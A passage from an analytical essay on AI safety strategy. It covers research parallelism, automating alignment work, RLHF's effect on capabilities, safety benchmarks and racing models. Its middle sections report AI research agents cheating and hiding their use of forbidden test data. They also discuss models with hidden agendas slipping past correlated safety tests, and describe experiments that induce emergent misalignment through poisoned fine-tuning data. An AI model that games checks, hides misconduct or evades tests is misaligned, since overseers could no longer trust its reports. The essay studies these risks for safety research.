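In the model, any researcher can supply the next unit, so doubling the yearly output halves the wait. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), Yudkowsky had already argued that safety research does not work like this. He expected it to be more mathematical than work on unfriendly AI and to depend more on insight, with each step requiring the one before. He thought the builders of an unfriendly AI could "cobble together lots of pieces", which many people can work on at once, and would gain more from computing power.

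The difference is easy to put into a formula. If a field needs S years of steps that have to follow one another, plus P person-years of work that people can divide among themselves, then *n* researchers finish in

T = S + P / n

Money raises *n* but does not change S. Suppose safety research needs 10 years of sequential steps and 1,000 person-years of divisible work, while capability research needs 2,000 person-years, all divisible.

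| Researchers in each field | Years to finish safety | Years to finish capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 200 | 15 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 2 |

With 100 people in each field, safety and capability research finish at the same time. If both budgets double, safety research finishes five years after capability research. If a project brings the capability date to within ten years, no amount of spending on safety research can offset it.

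Yudkowsky concluded that slower economic growth would probably be good news, because it would leave more time for safety research. Growth also funds more safety researchers, but he argued that it funds more capability researchers too, and that capability research benefits more from additional people. He did not propose trying to slow the economy, which he thought would have tiny effects and carry its own risks.

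Some commenters disputed the link with growth. One noted that a cold war between the United States and China would slow the world economy while speeding up research with military uses. This objection does not address the claim about dependent steps. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a broader reply in a podcast interview quoted in the forum thread *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*. Asked about speeding up safety and capabilities together by 20 percent, he said that it mostly makes everything happen sooner and matters little for alignment. He found it hard to say whether side effects, such as a change in how much computing hardware exists when powerful AI arrives, would help or hurt. He did not explain in that passage why he thinks safety research can be done in parallel as well as capability research can, so his reply is evidence of disagreement more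 than a rebuttal.

A better reply is that capability research has dependent steps too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that two teams who write the same paper achieve no more than one team would. Extra researchers help only if they can work on different tasks and combine the results. Suppose capability research in the example above needs 8 years of dependent steps and 1,200 person-years of divisible work. With 100 researchers in each field, both still take 20 years. With 200 in each, capabilities take 14 years and safety takes 15, so after the budgets double, safety finishes one year after capabilities instead of five.

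Jessicat, a commenter on Gooen and Shovelain's post, questioned whether safety requires more work than capability. She saw the aim of safety research as reducing friendliness to a capability problem, by finding a method that would produce a friendly AI given a good enough learning algorithm. Finding this method might take less work than building AGI, and any later advance in learning algorithms would also help the friendly project. She thought it possible that 20 very able mathematicians and philosophers could find such a method in 20 years.

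Gooen and Shovelain answered that the work of finding such a method would be their F, and that a small F would be excellent news. But jessicat added that a friendly design might need more advanced capabilities than an unfriendly one, in which case the means to build an unfriendly AI would exist first. Its discoverers would have to keep the means secret, and refrain from using them, until they could build a friendly AI. Gooen and Shovelain doubted that anyone could keep such a secret for more than about 20 years. So even if safety reduces to capability, capability research isn't harmless, and its value depends on who has the results before a friendly AI can be built.

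The strength of Yudkowsky's serial argument today depends on what kind of safety research turns out to be necessary. Much current work consists of experiments on existing models, which many teams can run at once. If such experiments are enough, more money can improve safety a good deal and quickly. If safety requires a theory of minds and goals that nobody has yet, his argument still holds.

### What changes when AI does the research

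The figures for S and P are in human working time. Extra staff can shorten only the work that can be divided among people, but an AI that does a person's month of work in a day also shortens the steps that depend on earlier ones. This helps safety only if safety research is automated in time.

Suppose that at the human pace, safety research would take 10 years to finish and capability research would take 12. After two years, AI makes capability research ten times faster, and two years later it does the same for safety research. Capability research then finishes at the end of year 3, with seven years of safety research still to do. If AI speeds up safety research first instead, safety research finishes before the end of year 3, with more than nine years of capability research still to do. In this example, a two-year difference in when automation arrives determines which research finishes first.

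*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will speed up tenfold before safety research does. It rates five areas of capability research and five of safety research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, combining the author's judgement with ratings from three AI models. The average ratings for each group, where higher means easier to speed up, show the basis for the forecast.

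| Factor | Weight | Safety areas | Capability areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Progress limited by labour, not computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies want to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little danger from AI sabotage | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Plenty of data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
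| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

The two factors with the most weight nearly cancel out. Capability researchers can see whether they have succeeded, but they have to wait for computing power, which extra AI workers do not supply. If the second factor had a little more than twice its weight, the forecast would reverse. The author spent about a week on the forecast and is unsure of the weights, so it is best read as a list of factors to consider.

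A commenter also objected that once AI systems can do week-long tasks, testing a new system properly will take a week or more, so capability researchers will lose the quick feedback they now have. The commenter added that many areas of safety research could continue with tasks that take minutes or hours.

#### Evidence from 2026

Capability research is already speeding up. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimates that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration comes from AI, which implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) note in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In Gooen and Shovelain's terms, if the world's capability output rose by a factor of 1.7, the safety output needed to win would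 rise by the same factor.

Part of the reason may be that AI has become good at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems from AI research and development. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while another AI system wrote all the code. The models were compared with the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 human experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the experts to reach the same score (a 2.3-fold advantage, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

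The final scores rose much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months. The problems were also designed to give quick, clear feedback. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, set models the harder task of inventing a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen that method, and their best attempt achieved 15 percent of its improvement. By this measure, full automation of capability research is still some way off.

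AI also does well at safety research that has the same clear feedback. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten faults that public tests already measure, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared the results. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

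The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, and did so on all seven faults the researchers made proposals for. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to write a single proposal and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

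AI is weaker at deciding which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the researchers agreed with one another about 77 percent of the time. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The contrast with *TasteVal* is suggestive, but *TasteVal* measures a somewhat different skill, since it scores models on how their experiments turn out rather than on agreement with people.

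#### Safety research that looks finished

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that we should expect safety to lag because it is harder to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Capability researchers can train a model, test it and try again, but safety researchers can't release a possibly dangerous AI to see whether it causes a catastrophe. They have to infer how it would behave from substitutes such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. People often judge such inferences badly, so an AI trained to win their approval will tend to make the mistakes they are least likely to notice.

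Combining the results of several safety tests is another source of error. Suppose ten tests would each miss a model with a hidden agenda three times in ten. If the tests fail independently, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. But if there is a 5 percent chance that the tests share a flaw that makes them all miss it, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5 percent, more than eight thousand times as high. Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AI agents to share more flaws than research by people, because the agents have the same training and often the same parameters.

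In Gooen and Shovelain's model, safety research always reduces F, but mistaken safety research leaves F where it was and may persuade a developer that F has reached zero. Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. Current agents do sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 agent runs, including attempts to hide the use of forbidden test data. They were able to exclude those runs because they had written the rules in advance and could check the code. Nobody can write such rules for judging whether the evidence as a whole shows that an AI is safe to release.

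#### The safety tax

The extra safety work that a system of a given ability requires is sometimes called its safety tax. The tax probably changes as AI improves. It may be fairly low for systems about as capable as people, because they have few ways to cause a catastrophe alone and their developers can still overpower them. It may also be low for very advanced systems, if by then people and earlier AIs have worked out how to build safe ones. The tax would be highest for systems moderately more capable than people, which could do great damage and might have automated capability research without being equally good at safety research.

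This is a conjecture, and safety research could instead be automated first. But it implies that developers can't assume an offset measured today will apply to later models. A developer that does enough safety work for its present model may need several times as much for the next one, while AI shortens the time available to do it. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, warns that automated research could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards.

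Developers can partly control whether AI speeds up safety research or capability research first. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* suggests that a company could give each new model to its safety researchers for a month before using it to improve capabilities. If the model made them ten times faster, they would do ten months' worth of work at their old pace in that month. Companies could also reserve a fixed share of their computing power for automated safety research.

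### Should donors spend now or later?

A donor who waits a year earns interest and may find that research has become cheaper, but might also be too late. Ignoring other complications, a dollar saved for a year buys more useful research than a dollar spent now if

(1 + r) × (1 + p) × (1 − q) > 1

Here r is the return on investments, p is the growth in how much research a dollar buys, and q is the chance that a year's delay makes the money useless. If r is 7 percent and q is 5 percent, waiting is slightly better even if research gets no cheaper. If q is 30 percent, a dollar has to buy about 34 percent more research next year to justify waiting. If q is 50 percent, it has to buy about 87 percent more.

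Recent forecasts suggest that q is high. Lifland and colleagues all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. But the same forecasts imply a high p for any research that AI can do well. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour and estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, not counting the chips it uses for experiments. The saving per project is smaller, because five agents running for the full 48 hours cost $960, while one person's proposal cost at most $1,200. But the $960 covered a whole search, including its results.

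The answer therefore differs by type of work. Donors can reasonably postpone paying for large numbers of experiments with clear measures of success, because AI will soon do them more cheaply. They can't postpone work that takes years because each step depends on the one before, training people who can judge what automated researchers produce, or developing the tests those researchers will aim at. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for only one test of a fault, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so a wide range of good tests has to exist before cheap AI labour is of much use.

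Holding back most of the money for a final burst would be risky even if donors could see the danger coming. They would have to find good projects, computing power and competent reviewers within months, when AI safety grantmakers already can't vet projects fast enough to spend the money available. And if most other donors are saving for later, early work is short of money, so an extra dollar probably does more good there.

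## How far does safety research itself advance capabilities?

Gooen and Shovelain's tests require an estimate of how much capability research a safety project produces, which is the numerator of the project's leakage ratio. Nobody has measured this in general. The best evidence comes from a long argument about one technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and from studies that compare models' safety scores with their general ability.

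Safety work can advance capabilities by making a product more useful. Alignment techniques did this for GPT-3 by teaching it to follow instructions. A more useful product sells better, and the revenue pays for more computing power.

Safety research can also reveal how models work. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might help a developer detect that a model is deceiving its users, but an engineer could use the same methods to find out why a model is bad at arithmetic. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), a proposal for funding safety work while developers race, treats interpretability as dual-use for this reason.

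Safety research also teaches people skills that can advance capabilities. Someone who studies the faults of frontier models has to learn how to train such models, and can later take that skill to a rival or a start-up.

Lastly, safety work can let a company release a system sooner, which may raise the risk even if the work succeeds. Suppose a company holds back any system that it thinks has more than a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Its latest system has a 3 percent chance, so the company doesn't release it. Safety work then cuts the chance to 0.9 percent, and the company releases the system, raising the danger to the public from roughly zero to 0.9 percent. If the company would have released the system anyway, the same work would have cut the danger by 2.1 percentage points.

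### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers (supervised fine-tuning). The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, the first model answered more requests, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

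The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. The final round of training took less than 2 percent of the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

InstructGPT was also safer in some ways. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in a given text, it made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But it also followed harmful instructions better, and when told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that models that follow instructions better are easier to misuse. They also concluded that investing more in alignment was better value for OpenAI's customers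 than training larger models, a conclusion that a company interested only in sales would also have reached.

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it described as a "sibling model" to InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022). The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

### Did RLHF speed up AI?

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers can't productively study the harder problems, such as models that mislead the people who rate them, until someone has built the simple version and seen where it fails. He added that more ambitious plans for supervising AI that is smarter than people, such as having AIs debate each other, use many of the same components as RLHF, and that people who have implemented one alignment method will be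 better at implementing the next.

Christiano thought his research on RLHF had sped up AI only slightly. He wrote that imitation worked nearly as well, so RLHF was not yet important to companies' revenue, and that others would have developed it by the time it was. He guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI in those years, though not among the top 10, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent, which comes to a few days over three or four years. He also thought that deliberately keeping AI less useful would backfire, because people would underestimate it for longer and investment would then rise more abruptly. That would leave less time to study systems that are nearly dangerous, and he expects most of the effective safety work to happen during that time.

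Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where Christiano published the post, disagreed strongly. He believed that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that its effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capability research. He also doubted that others had been about to develop RLHF. He said the only other capabilities-focused laboratory that had set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which he discounted because it employed many of the same people.

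Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use, many more people could try it, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected that a version trained only to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect.

Three comparisons bear on this question, but none is decisive. One is between text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released days before ChatGPT, and its predecessor. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022), text-davinci-003 used RLHF, whereas its predecessor had learned from human-written answers and highly rated answers by other models. Christiano considered the difference between the two real but modest. Other commenters pointed out that the newer model might have had different underlying data. The older model had also already learned from answers that people rated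 highly, so the comparison shows only what the last step of RLHF added.

Habryka pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which was notorious for its hostile replies. Another forum user guessed that Microsoft had trained it with the next-best method. If that guess was right, the next-best method did not produce a viable product.

In the third comparison, from Ouyang and colleagues, contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73 percent of the time over a model that had been through only the imitation step. That is a bigger gap than "nearly as well" suggests. But the comparison doesn't measure how many customers would have accepted the weaker model, and OpenAI could have improved that model by paying for more examples.

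Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreement once they compared figures in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka thought that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was willing to accept that, and estimated that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks in total. Habryka thought the extra money would hasten AGI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly to building AGI. That would raise Christiano's one or two weeks to roughly 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

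These are all guesses, and the last is the hardest to check. Four companies now plan more than $700 billion of capital expenditure in a single year, but nobody can tell how much smaller the boom would be without ChatGPT, or how much worse ChatGPT would have done without RLHF. The critics have a good case that Christiano underestimated RLHF's commercial value, but a weaker one that RLHF itself changed the date of AGI by more than a few months.

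One commenter objected to Christiano's defence that if others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would also have arrived without him, so his work made no difference. Christiano replied that making something happen sooner matters, as it does in most of science. His reply applies to the harm as well as the benefit, so the remaining question is whether having RLHF earlier advanced safety research by more than it advanced capabilities. For example, if it brought the necessary safety knowledge two months sooner and AGI three weeks sooner, it was worthwhile by the more lenient of the two tests for a single project. Christiano also warned that improving RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment, and that each project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure.

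In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) raises an objection that would hold even if alignment worked perfectly. He thinks the basic danger of superintelligence is that it will make catastrophic technologies easier to create, more than that it will escape control. On that view, much alignment work brings that capability sooner and does little to limit what people can do with it.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

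In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked beyond RLHF to safety research more broadly, asking how closely scores on safety benchmarks (standard tests) follow general ability. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine each of 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, which captured about 71 percent of the variation in the models' results. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability. The correlation is 100 percent if the rankings are identical, zero if they are unrelated, and negative if the more capable models tend to score worse on safety.

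| Benchmark | What a better score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | The model gives high probabilities to correct answers | 95.5% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people like | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | Its confidence matches how often it is right | 20.1% |
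| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, mathematics scores on the two main American college entrance tests have a correlation of 81.5 percent. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. They warned of "safetywashing", in which a company trains a larger model and presents its higher scores on such benchmarks as progress on safety.

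A model can look better calibrated on the Brier score just because it is more accurate. Researchers use both the Brier score and the calibration error to check how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and always reports 90 percent confidence, while another is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their calibration error is zero. But the Brier score, where lower is better, adds the chance of being right times the chance of being wrong, which is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second.

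#### What a high correlation does not show

Safety work can be useful even when safety scores correlate highly with capability scores. Suppose five models have capability scores of 1 to 5 and safety scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The correlation is 100 percent. If a new training method adds 5 points to every model's safety score, all five models are safer, but the correlation is still 100 percent. To find out whether the method works, researchers must compare the same model with and without it. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can be a fair measure when researchers use it this way, but they think people will eventually ignore any rule about how to use a popular benchmark.

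A high correlation suggests that larger models will probably overcome the fault without special effort. Safety research then only brings the solution forward, so donors may do more good by funding work on faults that persist or get worse as models improve. An earlier solution can still prevent harm that the fault would have caused in the meantime.

Another limit of the correlations is that they show whether capability raises safety scores, not how much safety research advances capabilities. To measure that, researchers would have to test a model's abilities before and after safety training. Ouyang and colleagues did this and found that RLHF slightly lowered GPT-3's scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss they called an "alignment tax" and mostly removed. By that measure RLHF did not advance capabilities, yet it made the model far more useful to customers.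 Ability tests can therefore miss gains in usefulness like the one that caused the dispute over ChatGPT.

#### Later measurements

The models in *Safetywashing* are now long out of date, but later studies support its distinction between what a model knows and how it behaves. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked a model a factual question neutrally to find out what it believed, then put it in a situation with a reason to lie, such as writing publicity for a company, and checked whether it contradicted that belief. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose harmful tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability.

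The most careful update is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026). Scores on knowledge tests had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks. Their correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models. It shrank to −0.16 across 40 models, with too much uncertainty to rule out −0.44. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, vanished at 18. Correlations from a couple of dozen models, including those in *Safetywashing*, therefore deserve some caution. The paper also found that models of similar ability from different developers differed in safety, which suggests that developers' choices matter, though the data can't prove it.

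Evidence from interventions supports the same conclusion. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, found that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than general improvements in capability would predict.

A benchmark that is independent of capability can still measure safety poorly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent tested only for known risks, and 79 percent relied on pass or fail rates that ignore how bad each failure is. A developer could do well on all of them and still be exposed to a danger nobody had thought to test for.

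### Training misaligned models on purpose

Some safety researchers create the fault they want to study. Christiano recommended this in his defence of RLHF, hoping to produce small, controlled versions of problems that might one day be fatal. One commenter objected that the closest copy of a dangerous future system would need many of the abilities that make that system dangerous, so building it would advance capabilities.

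The best-known experiments of this kind avoid that problem by making existing models worse. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested how widely the effect occurs and what causes it.

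Researchers had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. They trained each copy of GPT-4o on one set of answers, then asked it 44 unrelated questions. Only the copies trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models with no safety training also showed the effect.

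To find the cause, the researchers compared patterns of activity inside the model before and after the training. One pattern, which normally appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters, became much more active in every misaligned copy. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned copies made them behave better. The likely explanation is that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that bad advice in one field was enough to bring out a generally bad one.

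The study also found that the pattern became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad. The ordinary tests for misalignment still detected nothing at that level, so developers could use the pattern as an early warning. About 120 examples of good code were enough to remove almost all of the misalignment from the model trained on bad code.

Later work confirms the effect but suggests it may be harder to repair than it first appeared. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reproduced it in four model families, two from OpenAI and two from Alibaba. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after common remedies, a model can pass the usual tests but still misbehave in particular contexts.

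Publishing such findings carries a risk. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues note that someone could use the effect to sabotage another person's model by tampering with its training data. But the effect can also occur by accident, when a developer is careless about data or rewards a model for answers that only look right. Developers who had not heard of it would have no reason to check for it, and many organisations fine-tune models, so a private warning to a few companies would not reach them all. A criminal who wants a harmful model has little need of the research, since downloadable models already exist. On balance, publishing the effect, the warning sign and the repair seems clearly right. The case for publishing ready-made harmful training sets is weaker, although other researchers need them to check the results, and the later studies relied on Betley and colleagues' data.

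### Limiting the side effects

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that people could deliberately misuse alignment methods, but opposes halting alignment research, because poorly aligned models already harm people and would do more damage as they gain autonomy. Researchers could instead choose topics more carefully, delay publication, or restrict who sees the results.

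#### Choosing topics with few side effects

Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers work on safety properties that don't improve with general capability, and measure the correlation instead of relying on intuition. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism* proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability is below a set limit.

Such a rule would be easy to apply but might reject the wrong projects. Correlations are measured for benchmarks rather than projects, so a project's result would depend on which benchmark its funder chose. RLHF would look like capability research if judged by MT-Bench and like safety research if judged by a benchmark for toxic text. A project to improve resistance to jailbreaks would pass easily, although its success might be what allows a company to release a more dangerous model.

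The bigger problem with a strict rule against safety research that advances capabilities is that it would prevent useful work. Christiano feared that a safety community that avoided anything that might make AI more useful, perhaps including all engineering, would have no experience making its ideas work when they were needed. A strict rule could also exclude interpretability, which made the early warning sign for emergent misalignment possible.

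*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) suggests looking for methods that make an AI takeover less likely without giving anyone finer control over what an AI does, since finer control also helps people who want to misuse it. Another promising option is to filter out dangerous prompts before they reach a model. This adds nothing to what the model can do, though it may still give a company the confidence to release it. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 received perfect safety scores because their developers' filters blocked the dangerous prompts.

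#### Delaying publication

Delaying publication helps only until someone else makes the same discovery. If a rival would find a technique in four months, keeping it secret for a year slows the rival by four months at most. Meanwhile, other developers go without a method that might make their models safer, and outside researchers can't check it for mistakes. Delay is most worthwhile when a result has large commercial value and little immediate use for safety, and few other people are working on similar ideas. RLHF had large commercial value, but it was also immediately useful for safety.

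*Misalignment or misuse?* proposes that every technical alignment paper include a short assessment of whether its method could help irresponsible or malicious people. If journals and conferences adopted this proposal, researchers would at least have to consider the question, and doing so would take very little effort. However, researchers would be judging their own work, often before anyone knew how others would use it. Christiano's low estimate of RLHF's commercial importance shows how hard such judgments can be, even for an expert.

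#### Sharing results only among safety teams

Gooen and Shovelain suggest that safety organisations share sensitive findings only with one another. This would let more people use and check a result than complete secrecy would, but it would still exclude most academics and smaller developers, and members would have to agree on who counts as a safety researcher.

RLHF's history suggests that the boundary would be hard to maintain. Christiano recounts that part of his team at OpenAI began applying its results to products and then became a separate team. Geoffrey Irving, who had led the work on language models, left for DeepMind, and others went to Anthropic, taking what they knew with them whether or not it had been published.

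A company that kept its safety research completely secret could still use it to improve its products or release them sooner. Secrecy would only stop rivals from doing the same, which would give the company a commercial advantage and leave the rivals with less safe models.

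## Does risk rise with the number of competing developers?

The two-developer game described earlier shows how a race can make both sides hasty, but not how adding more developers would change the outcome. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models a race between any number of developers. In most versions of the model, more developers mean more danger, though there is an exception.

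### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

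The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 point to a team's score. If μ is 10, capabilities usually differ by several points, so skipping precautions seldom changes who wins. If μ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any fully careful team, no matter how capable that team is. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies and treats capability as how fast a firm could develop the technology with its talent and money if it took no precautions.

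The last parameter is enmity, *e*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so the teams don't care who wins when *e* = 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams are then in the same position and choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/n.

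If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing to a rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se, and the expected gain is ε × se/μ. The team's own AI also becomes more dangerous by ε, but that matters only if the team would have won anyway, so the expected cost is ε/n. In a Nash equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

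se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

With *n* teams, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. When μ and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

Cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount whether it has one rival or twenty. But in a crowded race the team seldom wins, so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness. The first few rivals add most of the risk. With μ and *e* at 1, the risk is zero for a single team, 50 percent for two, 67 percent for three and 90 percent for ten. Because the formula multiplies the enmity between teams, *e*, by their number, *n*, halving either reduces the risk by the same amount.

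### What the teams know about one another

The danger is greater when teams know more. Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the most capable team leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team has to drop to s − Δ to catch up. It will do so if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), the value to it of letting the leader win. The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to catch up. With n teams, the average lead is μ/(n + 1), so it is half as large with five teams as with two, and the leader can take fewer precautions.

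In the remaining case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. An able team is likely to win anyway, so it has little to gain from taking risks. A team with capability *x* chooses

s = x / K, where K = e(n − 1) + 1

and takes full precautions if *x* is at least K. The probability of disaster is

1 − nμ / ((n + 1)K) if μ is below K, and Kⁿ / ((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise

The table applies the formulas to races of two and five teams.

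| Importance of capability and enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| μ = 4, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| μ = 4, e = 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

The last two rows are the exception. When μ is 4 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is slightly lower with five teams than with two. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only low-capability teams take risks in this case, and that the winner is less likely to be one of them when more teams compete.

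That explanation is right when μ is large, but it needs refining at μ = 4. A team takes full precautions once its capability reaches 1.5 in a race of two, but only at 3 in a race of five. The winner therefore takes some risk 24 percent of the time with five teams, compared with 14 percent with two. But when the best of five teams falls short of its threshold, it tends to be only a little short, so the chance of disaster in those cases averages one in six, compared with one in three with two teams. Multiplying these figures gives an overall chance of disaster of 4.0 percent with five teams and 4.7 percent with two.

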